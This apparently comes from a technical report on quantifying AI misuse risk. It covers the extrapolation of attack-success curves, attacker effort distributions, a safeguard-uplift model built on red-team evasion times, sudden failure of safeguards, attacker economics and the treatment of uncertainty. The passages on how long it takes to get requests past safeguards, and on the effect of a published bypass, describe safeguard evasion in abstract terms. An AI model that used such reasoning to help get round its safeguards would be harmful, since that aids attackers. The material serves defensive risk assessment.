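Extending the curve requires an assumption about the tail, however many tasks are tested. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that *n* attempts per task determine the average success rate for up to *n* attempts but not, in general, for more, even with an unlimited number of tasks. If *q* is a task's success rate, the counts from *n* attempts give the averages of *q*, *q*² and so on up to *q*ⁿ. The failure rate after a larger number of attempts, *N*, is the average of (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which also involves higher powers of *q*. Singh and Singh construct two sets of success rates that produce identical results at 64 attempts per task. Beyond 64 attempts, the failure rate falls slowly as a power law in one set and eventually exponentially in the other.

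Some limits hold whatever the spread:

(failure at *n*)^(*N*/*n*) ≤ failure at *N* ≤ failure at *n*

The lower limit applies if every target has the same success rate (the fixed-rate form), and the upper limit applies if every remaining target is impossible (the plateau form). The other forms based on independent attempts therefore lie between these limits.

All the curves below start from 22% success at 100 attempts.

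| Assumption about the tail | Success at 1,000 attempts | Success at 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every remaining target is impossible | 22% | 22% |
| Power law with *a* = 0.1 | 38% | 51% |
| Exponent starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 with each tenfold increase | 45% | 69% |
| Every target has the same rate | 92% | nearly 100% |

Results at smaller budgets can rule out some of these tails. If every target had the same success rate per attempt, success after ten attempts would be 2.5%, compared with 7.0% for Beta(0.1, 9.9). But the earlier plateau example, in which 78% of targets are impossible and each attempt on the rest has a 4.5% chance of success, gives 8.1% after ten attempts and 22% after 100. A test with 100 tasks could not reliably distinguish the plateau curve from the beta curve, although they differ widely by 10,000 attempts.

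The rising exponent in the table is hypothetical, but researchers disagree about whether real exponents stay constant. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the tail for safeguards is not a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. Either pattern is mathematically possible, since a power law requires enough targets with success rates near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if such targets are much scarcer than a power law requires, failure eventually falls faster than any power law. In that case, an analyst who assumed a constant exponent would underestimate what patient attackers can do.

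Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty using the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, results from 16 attempts per problem were compatible with a failure rate at 1,000 attempts of 0.09% to 16.8%. The recorded rate was 6.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. These ranges leave out the ordinary noise from having few problems, so a real test would produce wider ones. Still, they show why testers who plan to extrapolate should make more attempts per task, even though this makes the average somewhat less precise.

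The beta fit overestimated failure on the mathematics problems, predicting 8.7% when the best estimate was 6.6%. On an easier set, it underestimated failure, predicting 0.001% when the best estimate was 0.2%, because a single hard problem accounted for nearly all the failures. The second error is about 200-fold, but it would hardly affect an estimate of harm, since an attacker would succeed almost every time at either rate.

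### Why plateaus on older models may not hold

A curve in tokens per attempt is also hard to extend because the point at which a model stops improving may depend on how its developer trained it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model trained on tasks that use up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning each. When people use the model, it may gain nothing from more than 100,000 tokens, or it may keep improving at a million or more, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". He thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did not extrapolate in this way, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

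To measure the effect, Tillman starts with a per-task level of computing that covers 99% of the computing used in training. The ceiling is the multiple of that level at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond that level divided by the gain expected from extending the earlier part of the curve. If the expected rise is from 40% to 60% and the model reaches only 50%, the slope is 0.5. Tillman suspects that many systems will have a ceiling of at least a thousand times the training level, or none at all. Outsiders can rarely test this because companies don't publish how much computing they use per task in training.

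A plateau on an older model may therefore reflect the limit of its training rather than the difficulty of the task. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a test's caps on turns and time can also produce a false plateau. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, although the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Analysts should not reuse one model's plateau share *s* for its successor without new tests at large budgets.

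If the token curve is still rising when the test ends, as AISI's cyber curves were, the last measured point is only a lower bound. Continuing the slope gives a reasonable central guess but misses sudden jumps. On The Last Ones, a line fitted to completion rates at 10 million tokens would have stayed at zero. AISI describes predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still allows models to complete harder tasks.

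### How far to trust an extension

A tenfold extension in attempts is reasonably well supported if the test covers many similar tasks and the fit passes a held-out check. Feng and colleagues reported a small error for an extension of that size. Kazdan and colleagues went further in some cases, but even 10,000 attempts per problem could not reliably measure success rates below about one in 10,000. They caution that AI companies may need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond theirs. For a hundredfold extension, the analyst should give a range that covers several possible tails for the curve. Beyond that, the result is better treated as a scenario than a forecast. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by up to three orders of magnitude, but many were off by more than a factor of ten.

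The range should widen with distance from the tested budget, because an error in *a* compounds. If *a* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 in the earlier example, predicted success is 30% to 45% at 1,000 attempts and 38% to 61% at 10,000. To find a plausible range for *a*, the analyst can resample the tasks at random many times and refit the curve each time. The held-out check gives a minimum for the remaining error. If a curve fitted to ten attempts misses the result at 100 by eight percentage points, the range should extend at least eight points on either side of the forecast for 1,000, and further for 10,000.

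The failure rate measured at the tested budget is also uncertain. If 78 of 100 tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts each, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 69% to 86%. Applying the assumption-free limits to both ends of that interval gives a success rate between 14% and 98% at 1,000 attempts. This range is too wide to guide most decisions, but it shows how much a narrower forecast depends on the choice of curve. Singh and Singh recommend reporting measured results, assumption-free limits and model-based forecasts separately.

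Statistical ranges do not account for changes in the model, the agent software or the target. Ten attempts on a single network, such as The Last Ones, also cannot be used to estimate *a*, because *a* describes the spread between targets. Even on that one network, if all ten attempts failed, the chance of at least one success in 450 attempts could still be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

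## Estimating how much effort attackers will spend

To estimate risk, an analyst needs both the effort-response curve and the effort distribution, which is the share of attackers of a given type who spend each amount of effort. For example, the specification for The Last Ones allows 1 to 450 attempts, and the expected harm depends on how many attackers would give up after the first attempt and how many would make all 450.

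For one attacker type, the average chance of success in a campaign is

∫ p(*e*) *f*(*e*) d*e*

where p(*e*) is the curve and *f*(*e*) is the density of attackers at effort *e*. If attackers fall into a few groups, this is just a weighted average. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, that nine attackers in ten make one attempt, and that the tenth makes 300. The average chance of success is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 10%. These attackers make 31 attempts on average, but reading the curve at 31 attempts gives 27%. That is far too high, because most of the attempts come from one persistent attacker, whose later attempts add little.

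### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, used an effort distribution to estimate how much risk an AI assistant adds once its developer has protected it with safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans. Their attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Effort is the time a novice spends. What they call an "attempt" is a project of more than two weeks, so it corresponds to a campaign here. The expected damage per year is

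R = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula *a* is the expected number of campaigns a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *t* is the time spent. The developer calculates R for three cases, changing only the success curve:

- with no AI assistant, using p_none(*t*)
- with the assistant but no safeguards, using p_pre(*t*)
- with the assistant and its safeguards, using p_post(*t*)

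The uplift is R in the third case minus R in the first. (The paper's equation for the no-AI case contains p_pre where p_none belongs. Anyone who copied it would be subtracting the risk of the unprotected assistant, and would usually get a negative uplift.)

Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and p_none. They also estimate p_pre, using tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities. To get p_post, the developer pays a red team to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards, and records how long each member takes. Members keep their accounts even when they do something that would normally get them banned, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban. The result is E(*r*), the total time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

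If a novice would make *Q* requests per unit of time without safeguards, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q*. The safeguards add E(*r*) to that time without changing what the attacker has at the end of it:

p_post(*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

For example, a novice who makes ten requests a day needs 30 days to make 300 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days instead of 30 to reach the same chance of success, so the curve shifts to the right.

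### A worked example

Suppose 70% of attackers spend one month on a campaign, 25% spend three months and 5% spend twelve. The chance of success is 0.5% for each month of work without AI and 2% for each month with it. Getting past the safeguards takes a fixed two months, and attackers can work without AI if that gives them a better chance.

| Time spent | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
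|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 25% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 5% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Weighted average | | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

(Multiplying the monthly rate by the number of months, without compounding, gives averages of about 1.0%, 4.1% and 1.85%.)

With 20 campaigns a year and $5 million lost per success, as in the earlier examples, the expected annual loss is $1.0 million without AI, $3.9 million with unprotected AI and $1.8 million with safeguards. The safeguards remove about three-quarters of the uplift.

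The 5% of attackers who spend twelve months account for 52% of the risk and 83% of the uplift that remain after safeguards. A two-month delay stops someone who would have given up after one month but only slightly slows someone who has a year. The result is therefore very sensitive to the share of attackers who spend the longest, for which evidence is scarcest. If 10% of attackers rather than 5% spend a year, and 65% spend one month, the remaining uplift rises by more than 80%.

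Average effort is misleading here. These attackers spend 2.05 months on average, and a person who spends that long has almost no time left after getting past the safeguards. An analyst who gave every attacker the average would therefore conclude that the safeguards remove all the uplift. Using the average overstated the risk in the example with 31 attempts but understates the uplift here, so there is no simple correction for it.

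The equation for p_post leaves out the option of working without AI. It gives anyone who stops within the first two months no chance of success, although the same person could have had a 0.5% chance without the assistant. If every attacker stopped after a month, the equation would imply that releasing a protected assistant eliminates the existing risk. Using the higher of p_none and p_post avoids this.

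### Fixed, recurring and variable costs

A fixed two-month delay describes safeguards that an attacker has to defeat only once, but other safeguards delay attackers repeatedly. The developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered methods, so an attacker may have to keep finding new ones. Suppose that each month of useful work with the assistant requires two further months of evasion. Someone with three months still gets one month of useful work, as with the fixed delay, but someone with twelve gets only four, and their chance of success falls from 18.3% to 7.8%. The average chance falls from 1.8% to 1.4%. Recurring delays are much better at holding back persistent attackers, although in this example they let the one-month attackers get a little help.

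The time needed to get past the safeguards also differs between attackers, so E(*r*) is a random variable in the paper. Suppose half of attackers get past the safeguards at once and the other half need four months. The average delay is still two months, but the average chance of success is now 2.7%, and the uplift is more than twice what it was with a fixed delay. The half who get through immediately gain more than the other half lose, since most attackers facing the longer delay would have given up anyway. As with success rates that vary between targets, the analyst should average the results rather than the inputs, or the safeguards can look much stronger than they are.

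### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning any error would overstate the risk.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of campaigns occurs each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each campaign is independent of the others.
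4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time success requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from any more.

The first assumption limits the model to slow routes to harm. It doesn't suit harm that someone could cause in an afternoon with a few answers, and the paper leaves such cases open.

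If the success curve is right for each campaign, the expected yearly damage is the same whether successes are independent or come in clusters. But if one attacker publishes a way past the safeguards, other attackers may need less effort to succeed, and the curve would then be wrong.

The fifth assumption is doubtful because, if every request takes hours of evasion, a sensible attacker will save the assistant for the questions that would take longest to answer in other ways. Such an attacker gets most of the benefit from a fraction of the requests, so the real p_post is higher than the equation gives. The sixth assumption fits a person who asks questions and then works on the answers. It does not fit the agents in AISI's cyber tests, which can use tens of millions of tokens in one unattended attempt. Those agents are limited more by money than by requests per day.

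The second and fourth assumptions have the largest effect because they hold constant the number of campaigns, the damage from each success and the distribution of effort. As a result, only the effort-response curve can change when an AI assistant becomes available.

### When safeguards fail suddenly

The same model can show how quickly risk would rise if the safeguards stopped working. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices begin campaigns at random times and, on a chosen date, a method becomes available that gets any request past the safeguards. A novice partway through a campaign keeps the chance of success they have already built up and continues along the faster curve for an assistant without safeguards.

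Averaged over many runs, the annual rate of damage had levelled off before the failure. It then climbed to a higher level, crossing the developer's risk threshold three months after the failure. The developer in the example promises to fix or withdraw a dangerous assistant within one month, so it would have acted in time.

The three months come entirely from assumed inputs. The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and says the one-month promise was chosen arbitrarily. The delay depends on how far below the threshold the risk started and on how slowly success builds up during a campaign. In the worked example above, where each month of AI work has the same 2% chance of success, the delay would almost disappear, because everyone already at work would move to the higher rate on the day of the failure. The paper's pseudo-code also appears to count a success when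 the campaign ends, which makes the rise look slower if attackers can do harm as soon as they succeed.

The simulation also holds the number and timing of campaigns fixed after the failure. This is probably its least realistic assumption, since news of a working method would give people who had never considered an attack a reason to start.

### How attackers choose their effort

Attackers who want money have a reason to spend more when success becomes more likely or cheaper. Suppose an attacker pays *c* for each attempt, gains a prize worth *V* from success and stops after succeeding. If every attempt has the same known chance of success, *q*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*q*. When *V* exceeds that cost, the attacker should keep trying until they succeed or run out of money. Otherwise, they should never start. At the earlier figure of $1,000 per success, an $800 prize is not worth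 pursuing. If AI doubles the success rate, the cost per success falls to $500, and the same prize justifies spending up to the entire budget.

Attackers rarely know how hard their target is. Under the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, their chance of success on the next attempt falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *j*) after *j* failures. A profit-seeking attacker stops when that chance multiplied by *V* drops below *c*. The table below uses a prize of $5,000 and two distributions, Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(0.2, 9.8), which have average success rates of 1% and 2%.

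| Success rate on first attempt | Cost per attempt | Attempts worth making | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | 40 | 15% |
| 1% | $5 | 90 | 21% |
| 2% | $10 | 90 | 38% |
| 2% | $5 | 190 | 46% |

Halving the cost or doubling the success rate more than doubles the number of attempts worth making. An analyst who assumed attackers would still make 40 attempts would estimate that the better model raises their chance of success from 15% to 28%. Including the extra attempts raises the estimate to 38%.

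These are the most attempts an attacker would make. An attacker who succeeds early makes fewer, so total spending per campaign can fall even as the limit rises. But an attacker who finishes sooner can also begin another campaign, and those extra campaigns should be counted in *a*.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to the choice of target. They consider a capable criminal group, short of both money and working hours, and write the value of an attack as

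value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Criminals have concentrated on popular software, even though it has the best defences, because breaking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Suppose an attacker earns $2 per victim and an exploit for the small program costs $50,000. The attack loses $30,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack makes $15,000, and attacks on thousands of other small programs might become profitable too. An effort distribution based on past campaigns would leave these attacks out because they weren't happening before.

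In one test, Carlini and colleagues compared language models with a standard tool for finding passwords and other secrets in half a million company emails. The standard tool cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords. A language model found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest services cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the language model justified its extra cost if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. This break-even point falls with the price of the model, and they note that one small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

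Their equation covers only attackers who want money. In May 2025 they judged that language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, but that judgment is now out of date given the results for Mythos Preview. The economic argument doesn't depend on that judgment and gets stronger as models become more capable.

A higher success rate can itself lead to more attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, and notes that attackers who succeed more often waste less on failed attacks and so profit more. In its worked example, efficacy uplift is 3.9 without safeguards and 1.7 with them. This ratio measures only the change in a campaign's chance of success, so it doesn't count any new campaigns that the extra profit attracts.

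The remedy is to let the number of campaigns and the effort distribution differ between the three cases, as the success curve does. For example, an unprotected assistant might lead attackers to persist, so that 60% spend one month, 30% spend three and 10% spend twelve. It might also raise the number of campaigns from 20 to 30 a year.

| What changes when unprotected AI arrives | Expected annual loss |
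|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | $1.0 million |
| The success curve | $3.9 million |
| The curve and the effort distribution | $5.1 million |
| The curve, the effort distribution and the number of campaigns | $7.7 million |

An analyst who held the effort distribution and the number of campaigns fixed would miss more than half of the uplift. The same error can make safeguards look less valuable than they are. In the risk model by Clymer and colleagues, attackers who meet an obstacle spend just as long as before and get less far. Some real attackers would give up or never begin. Others would switch to an AI model without safeguards, and the analyst would need a separate curve for that model.

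Nobody has measured well how strongly attackers respond to AI. A reasonable approach is to calculate the risk with no response, a moderate one and a strong one, and see whether the decision changes.

### Separating capability from willingness

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimated separately what attackers can do and what they want to do. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Their report, for the research organisation GovAI, concerns worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. For each class of attacker, they multiply three terms:

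expected damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year if they wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would want to launch one if they could. The main obstacle is developing an "elite exploit", which can take over more than 10 million systems without any action by the victims. The classes match RAND's five levels, and the table gives median estimates from the two authors and from a small survey of cybersecurity experts and of forecasters with strong records.

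| Attacker class | Can develop an elite exploit in 12 months (Halstead and Righetti) | Willing (Halstead and Righetti) | Willing (experts) | Willing (forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

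The attackers most likely to want such a worm are the least able to make one, which is the main reason AI help for weaker attackers could matter so much. An average over all five classes would hide this. The report considers a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of individual professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Multiplying 25% by their 85% willingness gives 21%. But the exploit is only part of a worm, and the authors estimate an 8% chance that such a person could complete the rest. Without AI help on that part, the figure would be 1.7%. The authors think a model good enough to write elite exploits would probably help with the rest too.

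Their full model implies that the scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. The survey also asked directly for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. In the AI scenario, the median answer was 41% among experts and 15% among forecasters, in both cases about three times higher than without the scenario. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but only four experts and 13 forecasters answered the final round of questions on capability and willingness, and the survey predates Mythos Preview. Estimates of willingness for teams of ten also run from 4% to 90%, and taking a median doesn't resolve a disagreement that large.

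The model has no term for the number of attackers in each class, though Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that they might now add one. The omission matters when only some members of a class are able to carry out an attack. If ten willing people each have an independent 25% chance of being able, there is a 94% chance that at least one is. But multiplying 25% by the chance that at least one person is willing can never give more than 25%. This multiplication works if either everyone in a class is able or no one is, as the report assumes.

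Someone willing to release a worm may also be unwilling to spend three months of full-time work making one. By RAND's definition, an individual professional spends several weeks on an operation. The effort distribution belongs between the two terms. Without it, the estimate applies only to attackers who have already decided to put in the time.

The report assumes that attackers' willingness is the same with and without AI, but the history it describes gives some reason to doubt this. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korea released WannaCry, which used one of them, within a month, and Russia released NotPetya within three. Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations. The leak may have given these states something they could not make. Or the states may already have had similar exploits but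 preferred to keep them for spying, since using one in a worm reveals it to defenders. If the second explanation is right, the leak changed what the states were willing to do because losing an exploit mattered less. AI that produced many exploits could have the same effect.

### Learning from past campaigns

Past attacks provide some evidence about how long attackers persist. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of the labour behind several early worms: two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, two person-months for Sasser and eight for MyDoom. By the same estimates, the average piece of malware took about one person-month in 2000 and about ten in 2018. Individual hackers released many of the major worms before 2005, then largely disappeared from the record as security improved. This suggests that they did not work ten times as long when the task became ten times as hard. But the record includes only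 worms that spread widely, so it doesn't show whether individuals stopped trying or kept trying and failed.

Records of successful attacks also exaggerate persistence, because attackers who spend longer succeed more often. In the worked example without AI, attackers who spend twelve months are 5% of all attackers but 29% of those who succeed. An analyst who took the effort distribution from known successes would estimate that group's share at nearly six times its true value.

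If the analyst knows the success curve, they can correct for this by dividing each group's share of successes by its chance of success, then rescaling the results so they add up to 100%.

| Time spent | Share of successes | Chance of success | Share divided by chance | Rescaled share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34.5% | 0.50% | 69 | 70% |
| 3 months | 36.8% | 1.49% | 25 | 25% |
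| 12 months | 28.8% | 5.84% | 4.9 | 5% |

The correction must use the curve that applied when the attacks took place, which is p_none for successes from before AI. The correction can't estimate the size of a group that never succeeded. If nobody who gave up within a week ever caused harm, such people don't appear in the records, however many there were. They matter once AI makes a week of effort enough to cause harm, and the analyst has to estimate their number from other evidence, such as arrests, failed attacks or the accounts that AI companies ban.

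## Deciding which parts are chance and which are ignorance

Almost every number in the harm estimate is uncertain, from the success rate per attempt to the share of attackers who persist for a year. The analyst has to enter each one as chance (aleatory uncertainty) or as ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). A quantity should be entered as chance if it varies from one attempt, campaign or target to the next, and as ignorance if it has a single unknown value that applies to all of them.

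The distinction matters because chance evens out over many campaigns, while a shared unknown does not. Suppose attackers run 20 campaigns a year, each with an independent 10% chance of success, and each success costs $5 million. About two campaigns succeed in a typical year, and there is a 12% chance that none does. Now suppose instead that all 20 victims rely on the same defence, and there is a 10% chance that a new model can defeat it. If it can, every campaign succeeds; otherwise, none does. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second case has a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of a $100 million loss that recurs every year until someone replaces the defence.

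### Probability of frequency

The standard way to separate chance from ignorance comes from nuclear safety. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. It illustrates the difference with a coin. A person can give the chance of heads on the next toss as a single number. But the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a frequency, and a person who doesn't know it can draw a curve showing how probable they think each possible share is. Kaplan and Garrick call this the "probability of frequency".

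The average of that curve gives the chance of heads on the next toss, but the average does not determine the curve. A person who knows that a coin is fair and a person who knows only that it has either two heads or two tails would both say 50% for the next toss. Over 10,000 tosses, the first expects about 5,000 heads, while the second expects either 10,000 or none.

In a misuse model, p(*e*, *a*) is a frequency, the share of campaigns that would succeed if attackers of type *a* ran a great many of them with effort *e*. An analyst who is unsure of p can express this as a family of curves, each with a probability. The earlier example, in which success rates of 1% and 0.1% per attempt were equally likely, has two such curves. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk and that a single curve isn't enough either. (Their curves plot frequency against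 damage, but the argument is the same for effort.) They noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. A family of curves shows this. For example, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 90th-percentile curve.

Some engineers object to putting probabilities on ignorance and prefer to state bounds. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. A "probability box" gives an upper and a lower limit for a distribution without specifying which values in between are more likely. Giving only limits is more honest when data are very scarce, but a probability box has no built-in method for incorporating new data, whereas analysts can update a probability distribution with Bayes' theorem. For effort-response curves, the assumption-free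 limits on extrapolation already serve as bounds, and an analyst can report them next to a probability-weighted family.

Li and colleagues also find that engineers still often mix chance and ignorance, although the theory is well understood. In the SaferAI method, for example, Murray and colleagues fit distributions to their experts' "epistemic uncertainty" and run them through a simulation, which they also describe as a way to capture "the large natural variation of risk outcomes". A reader who sees a wide range of annual losses needs to know whether it reflects natural variation, which means some years will be much worse than others, or the experts' ignorance, which means every year could be much worse than the central estimate.

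### How the purpose of the model affects the label

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, instead call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the model and can change when somebody builds another one for a different purpose. Gauchy, Feau and Garnier (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging*, write that engineers in practice treat uncertainty as epistemic if they could reduce it soon on a reasonable budget.

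Whether a company's network contains a flaw that an AI agent can exploit may count as chance or ignorance, depending on who is modeling the risk. An insurer with 10,000 client companies can treat it as chance, because the answer varies from client to client and the insurer only needs to know the share of clients with such a flaw. The head of security at one of those companies should treat it as ignorance, because a week of testing might settle it.

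The two criteria usually agree, but they can conflict. For example, someone may publish much better agent software next year. The analyst can't find out this month whether that will happen, so by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion it looks like chance. But if it happens, every attacker who downloads the software benefits at once. An analyst who drew the outcome separately for each campaign would average the improvement over all campaigns and underestimate the harm possible in a bad year. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered this kind of dependence the more important issue and warned that analysts may overlook it if they misclassify an uncertainty.

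The analyst should ask whether the unknown is shared when doing the calculation, and whether anyone can reduce it when deciding which research to fund. *Sensitivity analysis*, which ranks inputs by how much they affect the result, is a common guide to the funding decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) points out that there is no reason to include chance inputs in the ranking. In its example of a protection system, the load is chance, while the parameter that determines how loads are distributed is ignorance and belongs in the ranking.

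### Sorting the inputs

| Quantity | When it takes a new value | How to enter it | What would reduce the ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness: whether one attempt works, given its success rate | Each attempt | Chance | Nothing |
| Variation between targets | Each target | Chance across many targets; ignorance for one named target | Testing the named target |
| Variation between attackers in skill, tools and budget | Each campaign | Chance across many attackers; ignorance for one known group | Information about that group |
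| A model's true average success rate on a kind of task | Never, for a fixed model and set-up | Ignorance | More tasks and more attempts |
| Shape of the curve's tail | Never | Ignorance | More attempts per task |
| Elicitation methods that testers have not tried | Never, once a method is public | Ignorance | Stronger elicitation in tests |
| Gap between the test and real targets | Partly never, partly with each target | Ignorance for the shared part, chance for the rest | Trials on real systems, with the owners' consent |

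When an AI model succeeds in 3 of 10 test attempts, those results are fixed, but its true success rate is still unknown. A sampling interval describes that ignorance. The attacker's future attempts also depend on chance, so the risk model has to draw their outcomes separately.

A distribution that describes chance has parameters that analysts must estimate. The Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution of success rates represents real differences between targets, so its spread is chance, but nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly, and that uncertainty is ignorance. More data improves the estimate of the distribution without making the targets more alike. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains this for chance in general. Li and colleagues give the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its long-term statistics only from a limited record.

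Their simplest calculation shows how much this can matter. A structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If both are normally distributed, the chance of failure is 0.27%. If the average strength is really 45, the chance is 1.0%. A 10% error in the average strength nearly quadruples the chance of failure, and it affects every structure of that design.

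Untried elicitation methods are harder to sort because they involve both ignorance and chance. Whether a better method exists is a single fact about the AI model, so uncertainty about it is ignorance. If attackers have to find the method themselves and keep it secret, whether an attacker has found it varies between campaigns, and that variation is chance. Once the method is published, every attacker has it. An analyst might therefore use two unknowns shared by all campaigns, one for how much the best method would raise the success rate and one for whether it becomes public, and then draw at random for each campaign whether the attacker has found it privately.

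The gap between a test and real targets is also part ignorance and part chance. Real networks have security teams and fewer convenient flaws than a cyber range, so they may take, say, three times as much effort on average. The analyst's uncertainty about that average factor is ignorance and affects the whole estimate, while the variation of individual networks around it is chance. If the analyst enters the whole gap as variation between targets, it will average out over many campaigns, as if an unrealistic test were too hard about as often as it was too easy.

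### Many targets or one named target

Variation between targets can count as chance or as ignorance, depending on which targets the attackers pursue. Under the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution used earlier, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have a 22% probability of success. If 20 attackers each make 100 attempts on a different random target, about four campaigns should succeed, with a 99% probability of at least one success.

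Suppose instead that all 20 attack the same named company, which doesn't improve its defences in the meantime. The expected number of successful campaigns is still about four, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 41%. This is because the company is either easy to break into, in which case many attackers will succeed, or so hard that probably none will. The 22% is now a degree of belief about one company rather than a proportion.

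For a single campaign against that company, separating chance from ignorance makes no difference. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates this with a coin that may not be fair. For one toss, the randomness of the toss and the doubt about the coin combine into a single uncertainty. The two need to be treated separately once there is a second toss or an opportunity to examine the coin.

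The company can learn more about how hard a target it is by testing itself. If its testers make 100 attempts with the same AI system and all of them fail, the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds in 100 further attempts falls from 22% to about 6%. The estimate for other companies hardly changes, because many companies are hard targets and finding one was always likely.

Kaplan and Garrick described the same procedure for estimating how often the turbine at a particular power plant will shut down unexpectedly. The analyst first uses the records of similar plants to estimate a "population variability curve", which shows how the frequency of shutdowns differs from plant to plant. The analyst then takes this curve as the starting belief about the plant in question and updates it with that plant's own record. For AI misuse, the spread of success rates across test tasks replaces the spread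 across plants, and tests on the named target replace the plant's own record.

This only works if the test tasks resemble the targets that attackers choose. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success against half of all targets and a 0.1% chance against the other half. Attackers who make 100 attempts on a random target succeed 54% of the time. If they can scout a target with little effort and move on when it looks hard, almost all their attacks will be on the easier half, where they succeed 99% of the time. Difficulty still varies by chance among the targets they attack, but its distribution differs from the distribution across all targets.

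### Attackers who make choices

Scouting illustrates a general objection to treating attackers' actions as chance. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for weak targets and change their plans when defences change. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised methods that the US Department of Homeland Security was using to assess terrorist attacks. These methods multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and the damage it would do, much like the risk equation for AI misuse. Cox argued that assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, without modelling how they pursue their goals, can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates. He preferred a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against that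 response.

The multiplication also assumes that its terms don't influence each other. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that they do when the opponent is intelligent, because attackers go where defences are weak and the damage would be great. Protecting one target therefore changes the probability of an attack on another.

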